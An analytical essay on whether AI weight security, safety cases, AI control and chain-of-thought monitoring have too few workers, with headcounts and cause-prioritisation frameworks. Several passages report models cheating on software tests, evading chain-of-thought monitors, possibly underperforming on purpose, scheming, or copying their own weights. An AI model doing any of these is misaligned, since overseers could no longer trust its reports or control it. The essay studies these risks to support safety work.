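# Which AI safety work has too few people: model weight security, safety cases, AI control and faithful chains of thought

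## The four kinds of work and why people group them

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Researchers and funders often say that four of its many kinds of technical work have too few people: protecting model weights from theft, writing safety cases, AI control, and making sure that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. All four concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

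To make a frontier model, a developer starts with a very large set of numbers and adjusts them, through long computation on text and practice tasks, until the model performs well. The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and they are stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for purposes the developer would have refused.

Most frontier models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model repairing a program may write that the fault is probably in one function, run a test, note that the test failed and look elsewhere. A person or a second model can read along. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which joins one or more models to other parts such as a user interface or a content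 filter. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets the model but not the filters. The paper uses "agent" for an AI that plans and acts over many steps with little or no human oversight.

### What the work consists of

Weight security aims to keep a model's weights under the developer's control. Besides theft by outsiders, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, counts a model that copies its own weights out of the company, an insider who secretly trains the model further, and the leak of algorithmic secrets that would let a rival catch up on its own. The job falls mostly to security engineers, who might shorten the list of people and machines with access to the weights, search the access logs for unusual activity, or break into the company's own network to find a hole before an outsider does. Hobbhahn would like these teams to get each new model about three months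 before its release, so they can use it to attack their own defences and then repair them.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its writer starts with a claim, for example that a certain model cannot cause a catastrophe while the company's own staff use it to write code. The writer then breaks the claim into smaller ones, finds evidence for each, and spends much of the day looking for anything that would make one of them false. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) shows how demanding this is. A company that bases its case on reading the chain of thought has to keep that text readable or train another model to translate it. It also has to measure what the model can do without written reasoning, because the argument fails if the model could cause a catastrophe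 that way.

AI control is the search for safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against its developers. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a control protocol as a safety measure that withstands deliberate subversion by the AI system. In a simple protocol, a second model reads each of an agent's actions and passes the suspicious ones to a human auditor. Researchers test protocols in simulated workplaces, where a blue team builds the safeguards and a red team uses a stand-in for a misaligned model to try to get something harmful past them. Much of the work goes into making the tests realistic, with environments that copy a frontier company's code and machines, and attackers more capable than a script. AISI also wants to know how accurately people can audit flagged actions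 when they are short of time. Song and colleagues use "control" more broadly, for all monitoring and intervention once a system exists, so readers can't tell from the word alone which work someone means.

Work on faithful chains of thought tries to make a model's written reasoning a trustworthy account of what led to its answer, or at least good enough for a reader to catch problems. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility and coverage, which are roughly whether a reader can follow the text and whether it contains the reasoning that the answer needed. The scoring takes one prompt and any generally capable language model. In experiments described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the evaluation group METR had one model review an agent's actions and flag whether the agent was pursuing a different task in addition to its assigned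 one. The researchers compared stronger and weaker models in both roles and measured how much seeing the agent's reasoning helped the reviewer.

### How the areas depend on one another

Theft of a model's weights undoes nearly all the other safety work. AISI describes the same loss of control for open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose. Once the weights are public, developers largely lose the ability to monitor the model's use, limit who uses it or repair it later, and users can train away its refusals. A thief is in the same position as those users. Hobbhahn similarly argues that if the weights are not secure, nobody can guarantee that anyone is applying the safeguards at all.

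Control in turn helps protect the weights, because a misaligned agent with access to company servers could steal them. Some control protocols also come directly from computer security. Control benefits from readable reasoning too, since a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning has more evidence than one with access only to its actions. A change in how developers reward models during training, or a new design that reasons in numbers instead of words, could remove this benefit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls the opportunity "new and fragile".

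These areas supply much of the evidence that a safety case needs. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was not a full safety case, but it shows how such evidence can be combined. METR used an AI reviewer to read the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review, which depended on the reasoning being readable, also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the evaluation's results were not misleading.

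Such evidence can also become unreliable. OpenAI again gave the evaluators the raw chain of thought for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR (2026) could not measure its ability with confidence. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious, but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might simply have learned to avoid detection. That worry is now less hypothetical, because OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). AISI does not expect current control methods to scale reliably past a certain level of capability. A safety case built on either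 kind of evidence therefore needs to be rechecked with each new model.

### Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines

These four areas don't have to be grouped together. In a document from a conference with participants from 11 countries, Song and colleagues sort safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. They list preventing model theft as one part of building secure infrastructure for outside audits. People who group the four usually have a deadline in mind, and Hobbhahn's January 2025 plan is a clear example.

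Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. "Timelines" are forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, will arrive. He asked what he would tell a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan but accept no more than three months' delay. He deliberately assumed poor conditions: alignment research improves existing tools but makes no great breakthrough, there is no major treaty or legislation, and nobody is willing to stop racing. On those assumptions, research that first has to work out the fundamentals is too risky to rely on, which leaves mostly work that people can start now on existing models. I think this explains the grouping better than any similarity between the subjects does.

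The plan sets two minimum goals. The first is to have secure weights by the time an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. For Hobbhahn, this means at least SL4, the second-highest level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. The second is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, say tenfold, is not successfully scheming, that is, secretly working towards its own aims. He wants that AI to do much of the safety research for its successors, so if it were scheming, it would compromise everything built on its work. Such a speedup may be approaching, though tenfold is still some way off. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, probably mostly because it uses AI in its research. METR warned that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both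 the estimate and the warning in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Hobbhahn sorted the measures into two layers and called the first absolutely required. The first item in that layer is readable reasoning, and he wanted companies to accept double the running cost to keep it in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high. If reasoning stays readable and faithful, close monitoring of thoughts and actions is the main defence and control is the backup; otherwise their roles reverse. He called monitoring cost-effective and neglected, thought nobody had tried very hard to make it work in practice, and wanted a full team for it at every company. For control, he wanted something like a hundred times the work that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that developed the approach, had been doing, and he wanted companies to apply it to their own most advanced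 systems. These are impressions of a shortage and are not based on a count of people.

The rest of the first layer is evaluations, security and a better understanding of scheming. Hobbhahn guessed that building the tests for a monitoring or control method takes at least as much work as inventing the method. AI has not obviously taken over that work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations in 2026, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hobbhahn also doubted that any company could carry out everything RAND recommends for SL5 security within two or three years. Companies would have to choose among the measures, and some take years to build, so work on those has to begin before anyone feels the need for them.

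Hobbhahn's plan gives safety cases much less attention than the other three kinds of work. They come up in the second layer, which he considered important but lower in priority, in a passage about companies explaining their plans to outsiders. He liked Anthropic's published sketches of safety-case components and wanted more like them. The plan is decent evidence that one well-placed researcher put weight security, control and readable reasoning near the top, but it offers little support for grouping safety cases with them.

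Hobbhahn introduced the text as a "low-effort post", said that it had almost no theoretical grounding, and admitted that he was no expert in security. He also pointed out an inconsistency, since a company that will not wait more than three months may not pay extra for readable reasoning either. One reader complained that the plan left out work with governments, including demonstrations for officials and preparation for emergencies. Another thought it said too little about alignment itself, since control works only until it fails and monitoring helps only if companies stop using a model that they catch scheming. A third objected to the claim that omitting any first-layer item would very likely end in catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he meant that the risk would be higher than he thought humanity should take.

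He expected that in 2025 AI would reliably do machine-learning engineering tasks of two to four hours and sometimes produce research fit for a conference workshop. For 2026, he expected it to do eight-hour tasks reliably and sometimes produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The workshop paper came on time. One of three AI-written manuscripts scored above the bar at a 2025 workshop, though people had picked which ones to submit, according to The Brighter Side's *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. AI was less reliable than he expected. Claude Opus 4.5, METR's record-holder at the time, had a 50% success rate on software tasks of nearly five hours but reached 80% only on tasks of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 2026 expectations look unmet so far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*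 (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 35% of real research tasks of four to eight hours in October. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) claim in *ScientistTwo* that their system's papers outscore accepted conference papers, but they relied on automated reviewers.

Even a roughly correct forecast of when AGI will arrive would not settle the priorities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, distinguishes how likely a scenario is from how much good a given effort would do in it. Someone could think AGI by 2028 is quite likely and still expect their own work to do more good if AGI comes later. That person would have reason to reconsider the slower research that Hobbhahn set aside.

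## How to judge whether a field has too few people

A head count alone cannot show a shortage, because forty people may be plenty for one problem and far too few for another. A funder or job-seeker needs to know whether one more person or dollar would do more good in an area than in the alternatives. If it would, the area is under-supplied. People often call such an area neglected, but *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) distinguishes three meanings of that word: few resources go to a cause, fewer go to it than should, or other funders value its results less than the speaker does. Only the first can be counted. Hobbhahn's remark that monitoring was neglected could mean any of the three.

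### From the goal to the comparison

The first step is to state a goal precisely enough that people could agree on whether a team had reached it. "Improve AI security" is too vague, but "stop criminal groups from copying this company's model weights for the next three years" is precise enough. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks better than global health because it is an especially promising part of it. Someone can therefore make a field look more urgent by defining it more narrowly. This can happen with AI control, because the term has both a narrow and a broad meaning. If someone counts only the people who do the narrow kind of work but credits them with the benefits of the broad kind, the field will look far more understaffed than it is.

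The next step is to estimate what a solution would be worth, in a unit that also fits the alternatives, such as lives saved or a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. After that, the present effort is measured in money and in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. Some of that effort is indirect. For instance, most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers working on other problems. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who set out to solve the problem, and accounts for the others by assuming that doubling that group would achieve less. Weight security needs this correction because many of its techniques come from ordinary computer security.

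The fourth step, estimating what one more unit of effort would add, is the hardest. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, points out that a solution would usually still arrive without the extra work, but later. Suppose a field is using 40 person-years of work a year when it reaches its solution. In his model, one additional person-year beforehand brings that solution forward by a fortieth of a year, or about nine days. If the field were using 400, it would be less than a day. Nine days could matter a great deal if there is a deadline of the kind Hobbhahn had in mind, and very little otherwise. Someone choosing a job should also subtract what the next-best candidate would have done in it.

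The last step is to repeat the earlier ones for everywhere else the person or dollar could go, because a large benefit in one area is no reason to move there if an alternative offers a larger one.

### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version of this comparison around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt put the idea into mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted a version with three ratios. Michael Wiebe's *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* (2019) writes them out:

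- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three ratios, "% of the problem solved" cancels between the first and second, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar. Suppose solving each 1% of a problem saves 20 lives, each 1% increase in funding solves 0.1% of it, and the field spends $10 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it saves 20 × 0.1 × 10 = 20 lives. The formula also works for people, with "extra person" in place of "extra dollar".

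Cotton-Barratt reached his version by asking what a funder gains by paying for research now instead of a year from now. His answer was kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is all the effort invested so far and k is tractability. He had not set out to reproduce Karnofsky's factors, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound.

He tried a related formula on nuclear fusion, with rough guesses: $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. Benefit divided by spending is 200, and tractability is 0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 0.11. Multiplying the two gives a return of about $22 per dollar. If success instead required 10,000 times today's total, the return would only halve, to about $11. Because of the logarithm,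 a wrong guess about difficulty has a limited effect on the estimate if the problem might be soluble fairly soon. The effect is much larger if the problem may be impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, or is certain to stay out of reach for a long time, like sending people to other stars.

A serious objection to this procedure is that splitting the good done per dollar into three ratios helps only if the ratios are easier to estimate than the total, and often they aren't. A funder considering one security engineer for one company could ask what that engineer would fix in the first year, and would not need to know the size of the field.

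Another objection is that using neglectedness to favour small fields assumes that each additional person adds less than the one before. The multiplication holds even if that assumption is false. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) replaced neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of more work. According to the EA Forum entry, this version also covers problems where returns stay constant or increase. I think the objection about neglectedness is the more damaging one for young technical fields, as a worked example shows.

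### Two areas under diminishing returns

People usually assume that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same gain. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt explains why a research field might behave this way. Suppose it contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers solve the easy problems first, they must roughly double their total work to get the next batch of similar benefits.

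Under logarithmic returns, the total good is a constant plus V × ln(n), where n is the number of workers and V combines importance and tractability. One more worker then adds about V/n. Let area A have a value of 3 and 40 workers, and area B a value of 10 and 400 workers:

| | Value (V) | Workers (n) | Good from one more worker (V/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 3 | 40 | 0.075 |
| Area B | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |

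The next person does three times as much good in A as in B, although B matters more. Adding people to A remains the better choice until it has 120 workers, when the good done by one more person there also falls to 0.025. B should still be the larger field. If someone could reassign all 440 people freely, the best split would put about 102 in A and 338 in B.

A's threefold advantage over B is also less certain than it looks. On the scale 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, two points mean a factor of ten, so A leads by about one point. 80,000 Hours calls a gap of three points or less, roughly thirtyfold, a close call.

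Not everyone assumes logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024) reports that Open Philanthropy used them by default for its own grantmaking, but modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with returns that diminish more slowly. With those slower-diminishing returns, the value of the next unit falls with n to the power of 0.375 instead of n. If we keep the values of 3 and 10, being ten times less crowded multiplies A's figure by only 2.4, which isn't enough to make up for its lower value, so B wins. The ranking therefore depends on the shape of the returns curve, which nobody has measured for AI safety work.

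### When a field needs a minimum size

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the logarithmic approximation can also fail near the beginning of a field. Suppose A achieves nothing with fewer than 200 workers. The 41st worker then adds nothing unless 159 others join too, while the next worker in B still adds 0.025. The next worker now adds more in B, even though A's size and the importance of its problem haven't changed.

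Someone who can hire 160 people at once has a different choice. Putting them all in B would add 10 × ln(560/400), or about 3.4. Using them to bring A up to 200 people is better only if what A then achieves is worth more than that. A funder with a large budget and a person choosing a job could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same two areas.

The expected returns depend on whether anyone knows where the threshold lies. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) describes a problem that yields nothing until total effort reaches a critical amount, at which point it is completely solved. If that amount could lie almost anywhere in a wide range, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of reaching it, so the expected returns are roughly logarithmic again. But the version published with the Global Priorities Project also considers a task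 with an unavoidable, predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, so the first few hundred units have no chance of finishing it. A small team could still complete a fixed amount of work by taking longer, but it could not do a job that needs 200 people at the same time, such as watching a company's systems around the clock.

Work that has a real funding threshold is hard to tell from work that is merely expensive. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) defined tractability by asking whether about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable by that definition, including access control and the management of keys that protect model weights. Those ratings could mean that the work has a threshold above $10 million, or that progress is steady but expensive, in which case a small grant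 would still help. To find out which, a funder could ask what a team would deliver with a tenth of the budget it wants. If the team could deliver nothing usable, the threshold is probably real.

### Four different shortages

Even if another worker would be valuable, the field may be held back by something other than hiring, such as a shortage of qualified people, posts, money, or access to frontier models and the computers they run on.

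| What is missing | Evidence for it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | Employers with approved posts raise the pay, search for months and still find nobody suitable | Training, or help for experienced people moving from related fields |
| Posts | Employers turn away people they would gladly have hired, and newly trained people leave the field | New teams and organisations, and people to lead them |
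| Money | Capable teams have staff ready to start but drop good projects when funders turn them down | Grants or larger budgets |
| Access | Teams with staff and money wait for permission to use a model, or have to study a weaker one | Agreements with companies, subsidised access, placements inside them |

Vacancies and application counts are easy to misread. A post may stay open for six months because it is badly paid, so it matters whether the employer has raised the offer. If a higher offer only attracts someone from another safety team, the employer has filled the post without adding anyone to the field. Receiving 500 applications doesn't show that there are too few posts, because most of the applicants may be unsuitable. It would be more useful to know how good the best rejected candidate was and what that person did next.

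A field can have several shortages at once. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found a need for mid-career security engineers, especially from frontier AI companies, very large cloud providers or national security. She also found that, outside the AI companies, there were often no organisations able to turn policy proposals into working tools. Such organisations would need expertise or feedback from inside the companies to make tools the companies could use. Coefficient Giving was offering money for career changes and new organisations at the time, so money was probably not the tightest limit, at least for projects it wanted to fund. The field therefore wants people, but mostly people with experience that a new graduate doesn't have, and some of the organisations that would employ them don't exist yet.

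O'Brien and colleagues list too little money and too few skilled researchers among the obstacles, and recommend training programmes and subsidised access to frontier models. They also list uncertainty about which research would reduce risk the most. Hiring more people does not remove that uncertainty, and could put more of them on the wrong problem.

Access is the easiest of the four for outsiders to overlook, because a team without it may still look busy. Researchers can study the reasoning of a small public model for years without learning whether the largest models behave the same way. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol required the raw reasoning that OpenAI provided, and ten more researchers could not have made up for its absence.

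### Errors in measuring neglect

Papers are easy to count, but counting them underestimates the effort in fields where people publish little. A researcher testing prompts on a public model might publish several papers in a year, while a security engineer who spends that year reducing the number of machines that hold a company's weights might publish none, and may have good reason to keep the details quiet.

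Counting people is better, but only if the count allows for part-time work. Chaver estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions in the areas she shortlisted, the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. The first figure makes the field look two or three times as crowded as the second, and a threefold error is enough to erase A's whole advantage over B. AI agents complicate the count further, because two areas with the same number of staff may get different amounts of work done if agents write most of the code in one and little in the other.

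Companies also do safety work they never announce, and Chaver warns that she probably missed some of it. Eighty hidden workers in area A would bring its total to 120, the same as B's. Job advertisements and interviews with former employees can reveal part of this work, though confidentiality agreements may keep those employees from saying much. For a similar reason, 80,000 Hours is reluctant to score any problem as extremely neglected. Unless it has searched thoroughly, it assumes someone is spending at least $1 million a year on it.

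The last error is to assume that a small field must be a neglected opportunity, when it may be small because the problem is hard. Ageing contributes to almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a few institutes try to prevent its causes. According to 80,000 Hours, one reason is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. It counts neglect as a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, for example because they care less about future generations or because the work falls between two academic disciplines. People who tried the problem and gave up are good people to ask about the reasons. If they left because nobody would pay for work that was succeeding, one more person could do a lot of good. If they had money and time and still made no progress, a newcomer needs some reason to expect a different result.

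## How many people work in each area

Nobody seems to have counted the people in all four areas using the same method. The available estimates are 5 to 50 full-time workers for control and 10 to 100 for chain-of-thought monitoring. Perhaps 30 to 40 people have made significant contributions to protecting weights, many of them part-time. Safety cases appear to have no published count. Most of these figures come from people searching public websites, so they depend on how each search was done.

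### The size of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The author searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many staff it had. The technical list has 70 organisations, a few of them closed, and the non-technical list has 45.

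This method mainly finds people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that it misses many others, especially in universities and in China, and said his own centre had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Another commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. The technical list also overcounts by including Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

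The fivefold growth on the non-technical side is partly real. The European AI Office, which has 50 of the FTEs, did not exist in 2022. But some of the growth probably comes from counting more generously. The 2025 list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, though someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of them were relevant to the governance of very powerful AI. At the time of the earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a commenter found five people on the centre's relevant web page and questioned whether two of them should count.

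For technical work, doubling in three years means growth of about 26% a year. The author's fitted curve gives 21%, and *Methodology*, which explains how a separate review of the field was compiled, also suggests around 20%. No comparable count for 2026 seems to have appeared. If the unrounded 2025 total of 620 active technical FTEs grew by 21%, it would have reached about 750 by September 2026. This projection carries over any errors in the original list.

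The total also depends heavily on what counts as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research firm Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, or improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs. Most of them are in the teams that finish training models at AI companies. Counting all of them would nearly double the size of the technical field.

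### What the totals contain

The 2025 field count puts each organisation in one category. The active organisations total roughly 200 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in miscellaneous technical research, 120 in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and 100 in evaluations. The categories closest to the four areas are much smaller. The Arb review sorts work by research agenda instead, so one organisation can appear under several agendas.

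| Area | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (FTEs) | *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 21, under "AI security" | Outside its scope |
| Safety cases | No category | No separate estimate |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 |
| Faithful chains of thought | 4, under "CoT monitoring" | 10–100, under "chain of thought monitoring" |

The first column is a misleading count of the people in each area. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 50 at AISI as evaluators, although the Arb review lists both organisations under control. The column also omits the security staff of the frontier companies. Its 21 FTEs in AI security are at five small organisations, including Lakera and Palisade Research, none of which has a frontier model to guard.

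The second column fits the areas better but is very imprecise. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They left out standards and high-security data centres, so they have no estimate for weight security. One reader found that an entry on another agenda listed papers under invented titles, apparently generated by a language model. The team had asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the draft, but this evidently did not catch every error.

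A tenfold range in headcount is a serious problem for anyone who assumes logarithmic returns, because under that assumption one more person would add ten times as much to AI control if 5 people work on it as if 50 do.

### Control

The field count includes 11 FTEs working on AI control, 10 at Redwood Research and one at Luthien, a smaller organisation. This is a minimum, because the Arb review also lists people at AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A few dozen FTEs is a reasonable guess for the whole area, but published evidence doesn't rule out fewer than 20.

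Hobbhahn proposes a hundredfold increase in control work. Judging by Redwood's size, that would take about 1,000 FTEs if staff had to grow in proportion, which is more than the entire technical field in the 2025 count. AI agents could do some of the work, and companies could assign engineers who don't think of themselves as safety researchers. Still, at an ordinary growth rate of 20% a year, any area would take about 25 years to grow a hundredfold.

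### Chain-of-thought work and safety cases

Nobody appears to have counted the people who study faithfulness separately from those who use the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Named teams give a lower bound of about 21 people for the two groups together. Twelve people at OpenAI wrote *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which proposes ways to measure how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning. The Arb review also names Scott Emmons and Erik Jenner, both at Google DeepMind when they signed Korbak and colleagues' position paper, and the small research group Aether. The field count lists three FTEs at Aether and four at Geodesic, the only organisation it lists under chain-of-thought monitoring.

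The number of FTEs depends on how much of their time the company researchers spend on the subject. If the 14 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent a quarter of their time on it, and everyone at the two small groups worked on it full time, the total would be between 10 and 11 FTEs, at the bottom of the Arb review's range. The true number is almost certainly higher, because this estimate leaves out Anthropic, METR and university researchers.

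Counting the 41 names on the paper by Korbak and colleagues would give a larger but worse estimate. They include Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The list is evidence that senior people consider the subject important, but we can learn little from it about how much time any of them spends on it.

People working on safety cases are even harder to count. Neither the field count nor the Arb review treats safety cases as a separate area, and published work by Anthropic and others shows only that at least a handful of people work on them. The field count lists 100 FTEs at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, whose tests could supply evidence for a safety case. But running a test is a different job from writing the argument that relies on it, although the same person may do both in one month. Counting all 100 would make the area look well staffed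 even if nobody were writing a complete case.

### Chaver's count for security

The most detailed figures for weight security come from Chaver, whose post was online by 14 February 2026. She listed organisations and estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. Her shortlist covers five problems, but she splits the first into theft and tampering, which gives six rows:

| Problem | Examples of the work | Contributors |
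|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting SL5 into practice; rules requiring high security at AI companies | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data; planning for sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Unauthorised use | Identity checks; safety mechanisms built into chips | 2–10 |
| Verifying the use of computing power | Checking what a data centre is training or running | 20–30 |
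| Untrusted AI labour | Precise permissions for AI workers; monitoring them inside the company | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Watching network boundaries and computing use; plans for responding | 1–5 |
| Sum of the rows | | 88–150 |

The midpoint of the sum is 119, which matches Chaver's total of about 120 people. This suggests that she subtracted little for people who work on two problems, so the number of different people may be somewhat lower. By comparison, she estimated 150 to 200 contributors for securing critical infrastructure, which she considers important but relatively well resourced.

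Only some of these rows belong to the four areas. The theft row is about weight security. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, which covers the same shortlist, gives "AI control" as another name for the work on untrusted labour, and work on rogue deployments deals with what happens if control fails. Together these three rows have 36 to 60 contributors. But the untrusted labour row doesn't include all of control, because Chaver left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, such as experiments on scheming.

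Chaver's figure of 40 to 60 FTEs implies that the average contributor gives between a third and half of a working year. She did not show the calculation, but the figure is much lower than her headcount because her rows count anyone who contributed to a relevant project, whatever share of their time it took. If the same proportion holds in every row, theft has about 10 to 20 FTEs, untrusted labour has about 2 to 8, and rogue deployments have fewer than three, possibly less than one.

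Two other figures look much larger than Chaver's. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical track of 100 people at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit working out how AI companies could reach RAND's highest security level. That is at least two and a half times Chaver's total for theft. But the track consists of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and people from data-centre firms, who contribute time alongside their jobs. If each gave one day a month, the 100 would add up to about five FTEs. The group also works on risks other than theft, such as sabotage. Its size therefore fits Chaver's estimate better than it first appears, although she may have missed some members or judged their contributions too small to include.

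The other figure is harder to reconcile with Chaver's count. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These engineers presumably changed jobs rather than attending occasional workshops. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how many of them protect weights, since the total would also include engineers who keep services from crashing. But if only a quarter did, that would be about as many people as Chaver found working on theft across all the organisations she listed.

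The two counts may measure different things. Chaver looked for people who had significantly advanced the field with catastrophic risks in mind, while a company's security engineers may spend most of their time applying known methods. This distinction matters to someone deciding where to work, because there may be 10 to 20 FTEs developing protection against the most capable states while a single company has far more working on ordinary security. The reassignment also shows how quickly a count can go out of date, because a large company can move more people in one decision than a small field trains in a year.

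### The training pipeline

Newcomers to technical AI safety usually enter through fellowships, in which they do a research project under a more experienced person. An April 2026 estimate, based on research not yet published, was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish such fellowships that year. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many don't fill all their places.

Growth of 21% would add about 130 full-time posts in a year to the field's 620 FTEs, or one for roughly every 15 to 19 graduates. Some graduates will replace people who leave, and others will return to university or take a second fellowship. The field count also misses many employers, but even if there were three times as many new posts, there would still be at least five graduates for each one.

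If the average fellowship lasts three months full-time, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows do 500 to 625 person-years of work while they train, about as much as the whole technical field in the 2025 count. Staff counts include hardly any of this work. An area with many fellows could therefore be getting far more work done than its FTE figure reflects, though much of it would be beginners' work that takes up senior researchers' time.

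MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. That rate can't be assumed for everyone finishing a fellowship in 2026, because MATS is unusually prestigious, its earlier cohorts were looking for jobs when there were fewer fellows, and shorter or remote programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows. Employers also report a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise juniors, so they choose newcomers who need little help. More fellowship places would not relieve that shortage and could make it worse.

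No published figures show how many training-programme graduates go into each of the four areas. Most technical fellowships train researchers. This suits control and chain-of-thought work better than weight security or safety cases, because a fellow can run an experiment on a public model and finish a paper within a few months. Safety cases have no obvious training route. Very few programmes prepare people for AI security, even though nearly half of the AI-company jobs in one analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board called for information-security skills.

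## What expert rankings say

Two published expert rankings cover parts of the four areas. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers in the winter of 2024–25, and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked a smaller group of specialists to score security projects. Both groups rated weight security as important but hard to advance cheaply. The survey respondents also rated AI control highly. Neither ranking scores safety cases or faithful chains of thought separately.

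### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate these areas, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents chose the categories they knew best from a list of 20, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area in those categories, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

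The statement on importance was that solving an area's core challenges and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or an economic impact above $10 billion. The statement on tractability was that "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

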